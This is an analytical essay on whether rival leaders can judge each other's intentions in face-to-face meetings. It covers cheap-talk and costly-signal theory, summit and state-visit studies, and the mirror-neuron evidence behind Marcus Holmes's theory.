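# Face-to-face diplomacy and trust between rival leaders

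## Why rival leaders find it hard to know each other's intentions

Face-to-face diplomacy takes place in person rather than by letter, telephone or public statement. A summit is such a meeting between heads of state or government. After a summit with a rival, leaders often say they learned what kind of person they were dealing with. George W. Bush called Vladimir Putin straightforward and trustworthy after they met in Slovenia in 2001, and said, "I was able to get a sense of his soul." Sceptics now cite the remark as a warning, according to *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, a William & Mary article about a scholar who disagrees with them. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, later spoke of a president who "naively trusted Putin" and whom Putin then betrayed.

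Such an impression may not be evidence of anything, because Putin had just as much reason to seem straightforward whether or not he was. Many political scientists therefore give these meetings little weight, while many of the people who hold them consider them indispensable. Hall and Yarhi-Milo, in *The Personal Touch* (2012), argue that leaders rely to an important extent on their personal impressions of one another and take them as credible signs that the other person means what he says at the time he says it. Yarhi-Milo said in an interview (*Keren Yarhi-Milo*, Princeton Alumni Weekly) that leaders at the table think of themselves as intelligence analysts, and that their own verdict on "the other guy" sometimes has more effect than the intelligence reports.

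### Hidden plans and the incentive to lie about them

A state's capabilities are what it can do with its troops, missiles and money. Its intentions are what its leaders plan to do, and these plans exist mostly in the heads of a few people. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) sorts a rival's possible intentions by its attitude to the existing order. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power, a status quo state wants only to keep its position, and an opportunistic state would like more power but will not try to gain it while the likely losses look high. Opportunistic states are hard to identify because they can behave for years exactly like status quo states. Capabilities give some guidance, since a country without landing craft is unlikely to invade an island soon, but a state may enlarge its army out of fear as well as ambition.

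Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British judgements of Nazi Germany and American judgements of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. Intelligence organisations relied on the adversary's military inventory, which they had years of experience counting. Political leaders relied more on information that was vivid to them, including their own encounters with the other side's leadership, and sometimes passed over evidence that theorists would rate much higher. She did not ask whether either group was right, so her findings show that leaders use personal impressions but not whether they should.

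Asking rival leaders about their plans may achieve nothing, for reasons Fearon (1995) explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He starts from the premise that war is costly for everyone in it, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would eventually produce. One possible reason they don't is that each government has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight. Private information alone is not enough to prevent agreement, since both sides would gain by sharing it. But because each government wants a good deal as well as peace, it may also have an incentive to misrepresent what it knows.

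In Fearon's model, state A decides how much of a disputed good to take, and state B then gives way or fights. A does not know how bad a war would be for B. If war would not be too bad for A, its best choice is to take enough to run some risk of war. Suppose B first announces, without penalty, which interests it would fight for. If A took less after some announcements than after others, B would always make the announcement that led A to take least, whatever its true willingness to fight, and A, knowing this, would learn nothing from it. So unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

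Statements of this kind are cheap talk: they cost the speaker nothing, and an honest and a dishonest speaker could equally make them. Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. It was true, and it made little difference in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference, and the British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have grasped until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. (This half of the story fits the model less well. A Grey who reasoned as the model requires would have drawn no comfort from German politeness.)

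Fearon allows that words alone can be credible between parties who deal with each other often enough, in similar enough circumstances, to have a reputation to lose. He also cites work in which cheap talk credibly shows that a party is ready to negotiate seriously. Otherwise, he argues, a state has to accept some sacrifice or risk to make its message credible, for instance by mobilising troops, signing an alliance, or ensuring that its leaders will suffer politically at home if they back down.

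A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would find too expensive or risky to imitate. The signal is informative only if sending it would hurt a dishonest state more than an honest one. For example, a state that moves its military spending from offensive weapons to mainly defensive ones gives up the means of conquest, and a government planning a conquest would lose much more by doing this than one that is not.

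Leaders can also judge a rival by evidence that nobody sends on purpose. The American political scientist Robert Jervis called evidence an index when observers believe the other side cannot easily manipulate it. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an essay on his work, traces the idea to his 1970 book, which contrasted indices with signals that an actor can send "on the cheap". Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. An observer who thinks that governments start foreign quarrels to distract angry citizens will treat riots in the rival's cities as an index of coming aggression, since governments do not stage riots against themselves to create an impression. An observer without that theory will not connect the riots with aggression. An index therefore depends on a belief about what the evidence is linked to, and that belief can be mistaken. Much of the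 argument about summits is over whether a rival's face and voice are an index of his intentions or another form of cheap talk that a practised politician can produce at will.

### Present sincerity, lasting sincerity and the conduct of the state

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, and told him that there would never be a problem between them "as long as you and I are in charge". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Even if Xi correctly judged that Trump was sincere, he would not know whether Trump would feel the same way after a bad month. The assurance also applied only while both men were in charge, and Trump had two years left in office.

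Xi also would not know what the rest of the American government was going to do. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days earlier. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the treasury secretary and the secretary of state, whose agencies had helped draft the new measures, were sitting on either side of Trump as he spoke.

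Whether a leader is sincere now, whether he will remain sincere, and whether his state will follow him are separate questions, which people who praise or mock summits tend to confuse. Even a perfect reading of his face could directly reveal only whether he is sincere now. Whether he remains sincere and how his state acts depend on events, successors, legislatures and ministries. Part of the difficulty is what Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which two states may understand each other completely but still fail to agree because at least one would later have an incentive to break the terms. These distinctions also make past summits harder to judge. Putin's later conduct does not by itself prove that Bush misread him in 2001, since Putin may have meant what he said and changed course afterwards.

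### A small model of trust

Rival leaders can find it hard to know each other's intentions even when neither means harm. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the second state's response then frightens the first. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, stress that this depends on uncertainty, because two states that each knew the other to be harmless could cooperate. A numerical example shows how uncertainty undermines cooperation. Two leaders each choose to cooperate (carry out an arms cut, say) or to defect (quietly keep the weapons). The table gives one leader's payoffs.

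| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Leader defects | 3 | 2 |

This leader has no wish to exploit anyone. He likes mutual cooperation best, and what he fears is the 0. Let p be the probability he gives to his rival being trustworthy, and assume for simplicity that a trustworthy rival cooperates and an untrustworthy one defects. Cooperating is then worth 4p on average, and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Cooperating is the better choice when

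4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3.

His trust threshold is two-thirds, the lowest probability of the other leader cooperating at which it is worthwhile for him to cooperate. Trust here means a belief strong enough to make him accept being vulnerable. If two such leaders face each other and each thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, each expects 2 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting. Both therefore defect and receive 2, although neither meant any harm and both would have received 4 by cooperating.

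The threshold depends on the payoffs. Here a leader loses 2 by cooperating with a defector and gains only 1 by cooperating with a cooperator. In Yoder and Haynes's version, the loss and gain are equal, so the threshold is one half.

A hostile leader gets 4 from exploiting a cooperator and 3 from cooperating with him, the reverse of a harmless leader's payoffs, so he defects whatever he expects his rival to do. If the rival trusts him and cooperates, the hostile leader gets 4 by cheating, and a harmless leader in his place would get 4 by cooperating too. If the rival defects, either kind of leader gets 2. Both therefore gain the same two points from winning the rival's trust, which gives the hostile leader what Fearon calls an incentive to misrepresent his intentions.

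The strength of evidence about a rival's sincerity can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the rival is sincere than if the rival is deceiving. Multiplying the odds of sincerity before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. To move a leader from even odds (1 to 1) to a two-thirds probability that the rival is sincere (2 to 1), the evidence needs a ratio of 2. A warm and candid manner would qualify if 60 per cent of sincere leaders showed it and only 30 per cent of deceivers did. A more suspicious leader, who starts with a probability of one in five (1 to 4), needs evidence with a ratio of 8 to reach the same two-thirds.

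Evidence that can raise trust must also be able to lower it. On the same figures, if a rival does not come across as warm and candid, the probability should fall from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent.

### Reassurance through costly signals

Reassurance means convincing a rival that one's aims are not aggressive. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that costly signals can achieve this if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In his model the two sides play twice, first over a smaller issue and then over the main one. Both kinds of leader lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only an untrustworthy leader, by cooperating, gives up an attractive chance to exploit the other side. There should therefore be a first step large enough to deter an untrustworthy leader but small enough for a trustworthy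 one to risk.

The payoffs above and a probability of one in five determine the size of that step. Its stakes are a fraction s of the main issue, and the calculation assumes that harmless leaders take the step while hostile ones refuse it. A hostile leader who took it to look harmless would lose 1.8s immediately and gain 0.4 later, on average, by cheating the rival he had fooled, so the deception is not worthwhile if s is above roughly 0.22. A harmless leader risks 1.4s for the same average gain, which comes from real cooperation, so the step is worthwhile for him if s is below roughly 0.29. A step worth a quarter of the main issue would therefore separate harmless leaders from hostile ones. At even odds the range is much wider, from two-thirds of the main issue to twice its size.

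Offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst, doubt that such opportunities arise in practice. Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round game in a laboratory, with mixed results. Medium-sized steps helped harmless players identify each other, as Kydd's theory predicts, but players cooperated less than the theory predicts, and low initial trust hurt them more. Part of the reason may be that the range of steps that work is narrow when trust is low, so a small error about stakes or beliefs is enough to miss it.

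### Three views of what a meeting does

A private conversation requires little of a leader beyond time and some political exposure, so its defenders have to explain how it could raise a rival's confidence in that leader's sincerity past the two-thirds threshold. Sceptics think it hardly can, because politicians reach high office partly by being convincing in person, and deceivers therefore seem candid almost as often as sincere leaders do. If 60 per cent of sincere leaders and 50 per cent of deceivers come across as candid, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. An impression of candour would then raise the estimated probability of sincerity from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent, well short of the threshold.

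Others hold that the ratio is well above 1. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that human brains have processes for reading intentions in person, and that liars cannot fully defeat them. On this view, leaders can still make mistakes. At even odds a ratio of 2 is enough, though the leaders with most to gain from reassurance usually start far below even odds and would need a much higher ratio.

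The remaining view concerns what leaders want. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, holds that leaders who meet can form an interpersonal bond, in which they stop calculating the risk that the other will betray them. In the model, a bond changes the payoffs. If the harmless leader comes to dislike cheating a cooperative partner, so that its value to him falls from 3 to 1, his threshold falls from two-thirds to two-fifths. At even odds he now cooperates, though he has learned nothing new about his rival. If a hostile leader's payoff from exploitation falls by the same two points, from 4 to 2, he prefers mutual cooperation, which is worth 3. The meeting may therefore change his intention from cheating to keeping his word.

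The two hopeful views lead to different expectations. If meetings reveal intentions, some should leave a leader more suspicious, because some rivals really are hostile. Leaders who are good at reading faces should also judge their rivals more accurately. If meetings create trust, a leader's skill at spotting liars matters less than how well the two leaders get on, and an accurate reading of a rival at the start of a meeting may be out of date by the end.

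## The case that private talks between leaders prove little

Sceptics deny that leaders learn anything about each other's intentions from private talks, because a hostile leader would behave just as reassuringly as a harmless one. They can accept everything leaders report about their meetings, including frank exchanges, and still make this argument.

### What talk can convey when interests conflict

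Cheap talk is sometimes informative, and game theorists know fairly exactly when. If speaker and listener want the same outcome, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning) in which the speaker reveals everything he knows (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Lecture 4*). If one side's gain is always the other's loss, they do no better than if the speaker's words had no connection with what he knew. Thomas Schelling had already noted this contrast in 1960. Crawford and Sobel worked out the cases in between in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) and showed that the speaker, in effect, reports only which of several ranges his information falls in.

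Suppose only a leader knows how large a concession he needs to keep the peace, and his rival considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The rival would like to concede exactly what is needed, and the leader would like 10 points more. If the rival believed precise figures, the leader would inflate his, so the rival can't rely on them. But the leader can still be believed if he speaks roughly. He says "a little" if his figure is below 30 and "a lot" if it is above, and the rival concedes 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A leader whose figure is exactly 30 wants 40, which is halfway between the two offers, so he doesn't mind which he gets. Leaders below 30 prefer 15 and leaders above 30 prefer 65, so nobody gains by lying. If the leader wants 15 extra points instead of 10, the dividing line falls to 20. At 25 extra points it reaches zero, and the rival learns nothing from what he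 says.

Even rough statements about intentions are not credible. In the example, "a little" can be believed because the leader sometimes prefers the smaller offer. But a hostile leader never prefers to be distrusted, so he makes the same reassuring statements as a harmless one.

A summit allows a long conversation, which Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed. But longer talks don't help much if trustworthy and untrustworthy leaders want the same response from the other side.

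Sceptics apply the same reasoning to a leader's manner. In the earlier example, warmth and candour justified trust because 60 per cent of sincere leaders showed them and only 30 per cent of deceivers did, so deceivers have good reason to practise both. If 45 per cent of deceivers learn to show them, an observer who started at even odds should put the chance that a warm and candid leader is sincere at only 57 per cent. If 60 per cent learn to, the chance stays at 50 per cent. A sincere leader cannot solve this problem by being even warmer, because a deceiver can copy him.

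Jervis similarly argued that indices can lose their value once people know that others are reading them. A leader who learns that his rivals trust people who put their notes aside can put his own aside to win their trust. A facial expression that nobody can produce at will would keep its value even after everyone knew about it. Whether people have any such expressions is an empirical question that can't be settled by the formal theory alone.

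### Costly signals, and Rosato's doubts about them

Kydd argues that trust between rivals grows through costly signals, such as Gorbachev's arms concessions. On this account, a meeting can still help leaders agree on what each will do and how to verify it. But each should judge the other by whether he keeps his promises, and give almost no weight to the conversation in which he made them.

Even a well-chosen step may fail to persuade the people who most need persuading. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart. Leaders have more information than survey respondents and more reason to use it well, but they also have firmer views about their rivals.

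Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour, including costly signals, reliably reveals its intentions. A state that cuts its army may be peaceful, short of money, or waiting until it is stronger. He also distinguishes a state's present plan from the one it will have after reconsidering, which no act today can reveal because it does not exist yet.

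Sebastian Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, examines the cases that optimists about trust between great powers would choose. They include Germany and Russia in the Bismarck era (1871–90), Britain and the United States during their rapprochement (1895–1906), France and Germany after the First World War, and the Soviet Union and the United States from 1985 to 1990. Rosato argues that in every case the two sides remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and therefore competed for security. He expects the same of the United States and China.

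Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, replied to Rosato's article in the journal that had published it. Rosato shows, at most, that great powers do not become confident of each other's good intentions. In Kydd's model, they need only enough trust to pass a threshold. Britain and the United States were uncertain of each other around 1900 and still settled their disputes over Venezuela, a Central American canal and the Alaskan border. Rosato's cases are better evidence against complete trust than against enough trust for a particular agreement. If he is right that behaviour is a poor guide to intentions, though, impressions from a meeting can hardly be a better one, since a manner is far easier to imitate than a troop withdrawal.

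### Why leaders would meet anyway

Leaders spend a great deal of time on talks, which seems wasteful if the talks prove little. The University of Denver's *We tracked every overseas trip* counts an average of 1,508 foreign trips a year by heads of state or government in the 1990s and about 2,734 a year since 2010. *State Visits and Leader Survival* (Malis and Smith, 2020) reports that recent American presidents have spent a third of their days in office visiting or hosting foreign counterparts. Malis and Smith find this puzzling because officials usually know the policy better than their leader does, and leaders could exchange information by telephone or video.

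One explanation is that officials do most of the work beforehand, and leaders meet to complete the agreement. In *The Diplomatic Core*, Lebovic and Saunders (2016) studied the travels of American presidents and secretaries of state across twelve presidencies, from 1946 to 2010. They found that a fairly stable set of national interests and diplomatic routine mostly determined where both officials went, and that the president followed the secretary to a destination more often than the reverse. One would expect this order if ministers prepare agreements and leaders finish them. Lebovic and Saunders also found only limited evidence that crises produce a distinct pattern of meetings. If presidents thought they could best judge a rival's intentions in person, they might travel differently during crises, when those intentions matter most, although crises also make meetings harder to arrange.

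Leaders also meet so that others will see them together. A president who stands beside a weaker ally would look foolish if he then abandoned it. In *Making it personal*, McManus (2018) compiled data on leaders' visits and found that they deterred challenges to weaker states between 1950 and 2007, particularly when the visitor made many supportive statements and the host also had a defence pact with a major power.

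High-level American officials visited allies and adversaries for different reasons between 1950 and 2010, according to *Travel to allies or adversaries?* (Lee and Kim, 2024), which treats their travel time as a scarce resource. Visits to allies served defence and became longer when those allies faced security crises. Visits to adversaries followed the leaders' domestic political concerns.

A leader can gain from a visit even if his host tells him nothing true, because the visit can improve his standing with the host's public. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (2021), combined the travels of 15 leaders from nine countries with surveys in 38 host countries, and compared 32,456 respondents interviewed shortly before or after a visit began. The visits raised approval of the visiting leader.

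Hosts gain as well, sometimes through commercial deals. In 1978 the British government advised the Queen that a state visit was a "mandatory" part of an arms deal with Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator of Romania. France also used a visit to ease a car-industry deal with him, and its president, Giscard d'Estaing, later called the visit an "unavoidable calamity". Malis and Smith explain that a dictator would value such a visit highly because people who might overthrow him want to know how secure he is, and a visit is evidence that a well-informed foreign power expects him to last.

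Their model makes this precise. Let q be the visitor's estimate of the chance that his host stays in office. The visit costs the visitor ω in time, brings a concession worth η if the host survives, and costs λ in embarrassment if the host falls. Going is worthwhile when

qη ≥ ω + (1 − q)λ, which rearranges to q ≥ (ω + λ)/(η + λ).

If the visitor values a concession at 5, his time at 1 and avoiding embarrassment at 3, he goes only if he thinks the host has at least an even chance of staying in power. Anyone who sees the visit can infer that he thinks so, and some potential challengers will decide to wait.

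Malis and Smith tested the prediction on American presidential visits from 1960 to 2013, using data on 1,156 foreign leaders, 955 of whom lost office. Leaders who met the president, in either country, had a 51 to 70 per cent lower risk of removal from office that year, after controlling for economic growth, elections, unrest, trade, aid and alliances. The association was strongest for coups and other irregular removals, where failed challengers have most to fear. In return, leaders voted more closely with the United States at the United Nations and imported more American goods.

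Selection explains some of the association between presidential visits and leaders' survival. American presidents exchanged visits with Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua in 1967, 1968, 1970 and 1971, then stopped as his position weakened, although American aid continued until his fall in 1979. If presidents avoid leaders who are about to fall, the leaders they meet will mostly survive. Malis and Smith reply that if selection explained the whole association, it would be weakest in unstable countries, where the president is most likely to guess wrong, but it was stronger there. This is a reasonable argument that visits deter some challengers, but it does not establish how many. By Malis and Smith's own theory, the president acts on private information about the host's strength. Controlling for public information cannot remove that effect, so the 51 to 70 per cent must include some selection.

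These studies give leaders good reasons to meet even if private conversation has no value as evidence of intentions. But they cannot show that it has no such value, because none of them measured whether the visitor understood his host's intentions any better afterwards, and most of the visits were not between rivals.

### When private words can inform

Some scholars who accept the sceptics' methods think private diplomacy can still be informative. Anne Sartori argues that a state caught bluffing will find it harder to persuade others next time, so it usually has reason to be honest even when no one outside the room can hear. Suppose each dispute has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a leader can expect four more. If being believed is worth 1 to him each time, he tells the truth unless a lie would gain him more than 4. If the chance is only 50 per cent, he can expect just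 one more, and a lie worth 2 is tempting. Reputation therefore does more to keep leaders honest when they have little to gain by lying, and a leader close to retirement may not care much about his reputation.

Shuhei Kurizaki stresses that secrecy lets the side that receives a threat give way without public humiliation, so a private threat may succeed where a public one would force both sides to stand firm. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that any threat is risky because it changes how the target sees the state making it, and the target may respond by arming or seeking allies. Only a state that cares enough about the issue will accept this risk, so its threat, public or private, is evidence that it cares. Trager also finds that war can result when a resolved state keeps quiet to avoid provoking such a response.

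Trager's result is a better reason to believe private threats than private reassurances. A leader who privately says he will fight over an island gives his rival a reason to prepare, whereas one who says he has no interest in it gives his rival a reason to relax, which a hostile leader would welcome. A sceptic can therefore consistently believe threats made in private talks and dismiss reassurances.

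Friendly words need a cost behind them to be credible. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) model states that reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative outward narrative. This can be credible because a hostile state must hide the policies that contradict its narrative, and hiding them is costly. In *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, the cost comes from businesses that adjust to the prospect of cooperation. If the adjustments are expensive enough, cooperative leaders can reveal themselves just by saying what they intend. This mechanism can't make talks that stay private more credible, because businesses can't adjust to a promise they haven't heard.

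*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) compares private statements with public statements and actions in the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union threatened Western access to West Berlin. It draws on more than 18,000 documents, using State Department cables for what Soviet officials said privately, records from a CIA monitoring service for what they said publicly, and White House papers for how American policymakers interpreted these statements. Katagiri and Min coded a sample of passages by hand for signs that the Soviet Union was willing to use force, then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They added 91 hostile acts reported in the New York Times, most of which involved stopping military convoys. They then compared the private statements, public statements and hostile acts week by week with the number of White House documents that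 expressed concern.

In the April 2018 preprint, one more hostile act eventually raised that number by 12 to 15 per cent of its average, and one more private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5 to 8 per cent. Public statements had no detectable effect. Katagiri and Min think this is because public statements are numerous and address many audiences, while a private message has one recipient and a clearer purpose.

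Actions can also be ambiguous. During the Middle East war of October 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to impress Moscow, but many Soviet leaders concluded that the alert was meant to distract Americans from Watergate. According to Katagiri and Min, private communication resolved the confusion.

The Berlin results support the sceptics' view that deeds matter more than words, but count against the idea that private words are worthless. They are less clear on whether private words matter more than public ones, because the estimate for senior officials' public statements is so imprecise that their effect could be as large as that of private statements. The results also provide little evidence about summits. Most of the Soviet officials in the cables were not leaders, and the conversations were about willingness to fight, a subject on which Trager's reasoning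 suggests private words would be believed. A rise in White House concern also shows only that Americans took a message seriously, and they may have been wrong to do so.

### Evidence that would count against the sceptics

The sceptical view is hard to defend as a description of how leaders behave. Its models imply that leaders ignore a rival's charm, but Yarhi-Milo found that they rely a good deal on personal impressions. This finding does not refute the claim that leaders should not rely on them. More testimony from leaders who felt convinced cannot refute it either, because leaders who had been deceived would say the same thing.

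Evidence that lying in person is difficult or risky could weaken the sceptics' case. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one extreme of a continuum, where lying has no direct drawback for the liar. If deceiving a rival face to face took so much effort, or carried so great a risk of exposure, that a hostile leader lost more by it than he gained from being trusted, he would not attempt it, and his rival could believe reassurance given in person. An experiment could test this by paying people to deceive, giving them time to rehearse, and asking observers to judge them either in person or from a transcript. If the observers in the room did better, and continued to do better as the deceivers gained practice, the deceivers would not be imitating honest people as well as the sceptics say they must.

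Testing whether real summits help leaders judge their rivals would require records from before and after each meeting. A leader's estimate of his rival would have to become more accurate, and more accurate than that of an adviser who read the full transcript but was not in the room. Some leaders should come home rightly more trusting, and others rightly more alarmed. A leader trusting a rival who later cooperated would not be enough evidence. The rival may have cooperated because he was trusted, or the leader may have been responding to a troop withdrawal in the same month. A fair test would also have to include forgotten meetings, since memoirs and histories favour the occasions when a leader's instinct turned out spectacularly right or wrong.

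## The case that leaders can read each other's intentions in person

Sartori, Kurizaki and Trager explain why a leader might have reason to be honest in private. In their models, the listener learns from what the speaker chooses to say, and would learn as much from a letter. Wong (2016), in *Emotions and the Communication of Intentions in Face-to-face Diplomacy*, objects that these models leave out what negotiators can learn by watching each other. John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, would reply that intentions exist only in policymakers' minds, where nobody can observe or measure them. Marcus Holmes disagrees, arguing that people can perceive intentions, within limits, much as they perceive movements.

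### How one leader's brain might register another's intentions

Holmes set out his theory in his 2013 article and extended it in a book, *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018). According to the theory, a person's intentions affect how he moves. A man who is about to walk out of a meeting shifts his weight, and one who is hiding his irritation may tighten his jaw. When another person sees such a movement, Holmes argues, her brain simulates it, using some of the same circuits that would produce the movement in her. Neuroscientists call these circuits the mirroring system. The simulation gives her a sense of what she would intend if she moved like that, and so of what he intends. In a review of the book, de Posch (2018) calls this sense a "pre-reflective image" of the other person's intention, or an intuition. It comes before any reasoning about whether that person has a motive to lie.

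A practised politician can control his words and much of his manner, so the theory also depends on some expressions being hard to fake. In William & Mary's *FaceTime vs. face time*, Holmes points to microexpressions, which cross the face too quickly for most people to notice consciously. He says the brain can still process them and they can be clues to whether a speaker is sincere or hiding something. A letter contains none of this evidence, and a telephone call preserves only the voice. Holmes also doubts that video can replace meeting in person. He concluded in 2013 that leaders who meet can know each other's intentions with more certainty than game-theoretic models predict, even when they have strong reasons for distrust.

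Simulation alone would not expose a liar. Suppose a hostile leader smiles warmly while promising to scrap his missiles. If his rival's brain simply copies the smile, a good fake becomes more convincing. The rival can detect the lie only if the false smile differs from a sincere one and the rival's brain registers the difference. Holmes's answer to the sceptics therefore depends less on the mirroring system than on whether faces involuntarily reveal deception.

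Psychologists disagree about whether facial expressions reveal what a person feels. Gratch, in *True emotion vs. social intentions in nonverbal communication*, describes a long dispute between followers of Paul Ekman, who hold that emotions leak into the face, and followers of Alan Fridlund, who think expressions mainly serve social ends. In Fridlund's view, a smile is more like an offer than a measure of emotion. If he is right, much of what a leader sees in a counterpart's face is another form of cheap talk. Both accounts may be partly true, since a person can smile on purpose and still do it badly. But in most lie detection experiments, people do only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the leaked signs are faint or that observers make little use of them.

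### When leaders should succeed, and when they should fail

According to de Posch, Holmes expects a leader's success in reading a rival to depend greatly on empathy. He expects leaders with high emotional intelligence to do best, and narcissists and psychopaths to do badly. Familiarity, gender, social norms, membership of different social groups and the strength of a leader's existing beliefs may also matter.

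A very suspicious leader may read the evidence correctly and still refuse to cooperate, because his estimate started too far below the trust threshold. Holmes describes a different failure, in which a leader has the right intuition but dismisses it because it conflicts with his beliefs. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein treats this as the normal reaction to an enemy in *Roundtable XI-4* (2019), a discussion by Jervis, Stein and colleagues of a related book by Wheeler, because people who have classed someone as hostile usually explain away his peaceful signals.

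In his case study of Munich, Holmes argues that Chamberlain sensed Hitler's ruthlessness and then let vanity and hope override the impression. His other cases are the Reagan–Gorbachev summits, Gorbachev's dealings with George H. W. Bush, and the negotiations between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978.

The Bush case is attractive as a test because the president at first avoided relying on personal contact. In early 1989 he paused relations with Moscow, believing he could learn more about Soviet intentions from other indicators than from talks with Gorbachev. After the Berlin Wall fell that November, he changed course, met Gorbachev at Malta in December, and entered a series of talks about Germany's future. Holmes credits these meetings with much of the timing and outcome of German reunification, including Bush's decision to press for a united Germany inside NATO. But Bush had also just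 seen Gorbachev make a major sacrifice by letting the Wall fall without sending in troops. Because this came within weeks of their meeting, it is hard to tell which changed Bush's mind.

At Camp David, direct talks between Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, and Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, went badly. According to de Posch, Holmes attributes this to their arguing over historical grievances rather than specific intentions. President Jimmy Carter then met each of them separately, and each came to understand what the other wanted. In-person diplomacy succeeded, but the case fits poorly with the theory that leaders can read each other's intentions in person, because Begin was not watching Sadat's face when he learned what Sadat would accept. At most, Carter read both men and told each what he had learned, much as a good ambassador would.

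All four of Holmes's cases ended in an agreement of some kind. He chose them for their diversity and because historians argue about them, which is reasonable for developing a theory, but they cannot show how often meetings improve a leader's judgement. The theory's exceptions for narcissism and stubborn beliefs also make it difficult to refute, because any inaccurate judgement could be attributed to one of them. A proper test would rate leaders for empathy, vanity and prior beliefs before they met, and use those ratings to predict which leaders would judge their rivals well.

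### What mirror neurons do

Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform a similar one. Researchers at the University of Parma discovered them in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s. In *Action Recognition in the Premotor Cortex* (1996), Vittorio Gallese, Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues reported recordings from 532 cells in an area that helps prepare hand and mouth movements. Ninety-two fired both when the monkey handled an object and when it watched an experimenter do so.

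In a later experiment, reported in *Parietal Lobe* (2005), Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues compared how cells responded when a monkey grasped something to eat it and when it grasped something to put it in a container. Many cells responded differently in the two cases, although the grasp was much the same. Mirror neurons showed the same difference when the monkey only watched. Fogassi and colleagues took this as a sign that the cells register why someone is grasping as well as what the hand is doing. Sceptics replied that the monkey could see whether there was a container on the table, so the cells might have been responding to a conclusion that another part of the brain had already reached.

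Evidence from humans is harder to obtain because surgeons rarely have a medical reason to put electrodes in a person's brain. Brain scans can show that the same region is active when a person performs an action and when they watch it, but each measurement covers too many cells to show whether the same ones are responding. In 2010 Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded single cells in 21 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for treatment. The patients grasped objects, smiled and frowned, and watched other people do the same. Some cells responded both when patients performed an action and when they watched it. Humans therefore appear to have cells with mirror properties, including some that respond to facial expressions, but the study does not show that people understand each other because of these cells.

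Gregory Hickok, a cognitive scientist, made that objection at length in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding in Monkeys and Humans* (2009). He pointed out that nobody had shown that monkeys use mirror neurons to understand anything. The cells might instead help a monkey choose its own next movement, since what others are doing is usually relevant to that choice. He also argued that if people understood actions by simulating them, those who lost the ability to perform an action should lose the ability to understand it too. Yet some patients with severe damage to speech production still understand speech well. People also easily understand actions they can't perform themselves, such as a dog barking or a bird flying away.

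Rizzolatti and other defenders accept that there are several ways to understand an action. They maintain that mirror neurons contribute an understanding "from the inside", which an observer who merely recognises the movement would lack. Holmes needs a stronger claim, because a person who understands a grasping movement from the inside may still be unable to tell whether someone means to honour a treaty.

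More direct evidence has since come from patients and from experiments that briefly disrupt part of the brain with magnetic stimulation. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed this evidence in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022). They concluded that the areas containing mirror neurons help people to imitate body movements and to process observed actions at a low level, such as telling one type of grip from another. They did not find that these areas help people to infer what someone intends. They also found strong support for the idea that mirror neurons acquire their properties through ordinary learning, as people repeatedly see an action while performing it.

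This weakens the distinctive part of Holmes's theory. If people inferred intentions through a specialised, automatic process, we would have some reason to expect them to do it well even with a stranger who wanted to mislead them. But associations learned from experience work best in conditions like those in which people learned them. A leader whose experience of faces comes mostly from his own country's politicians may misjudge a foreign rival who has learned different habits of self-control.

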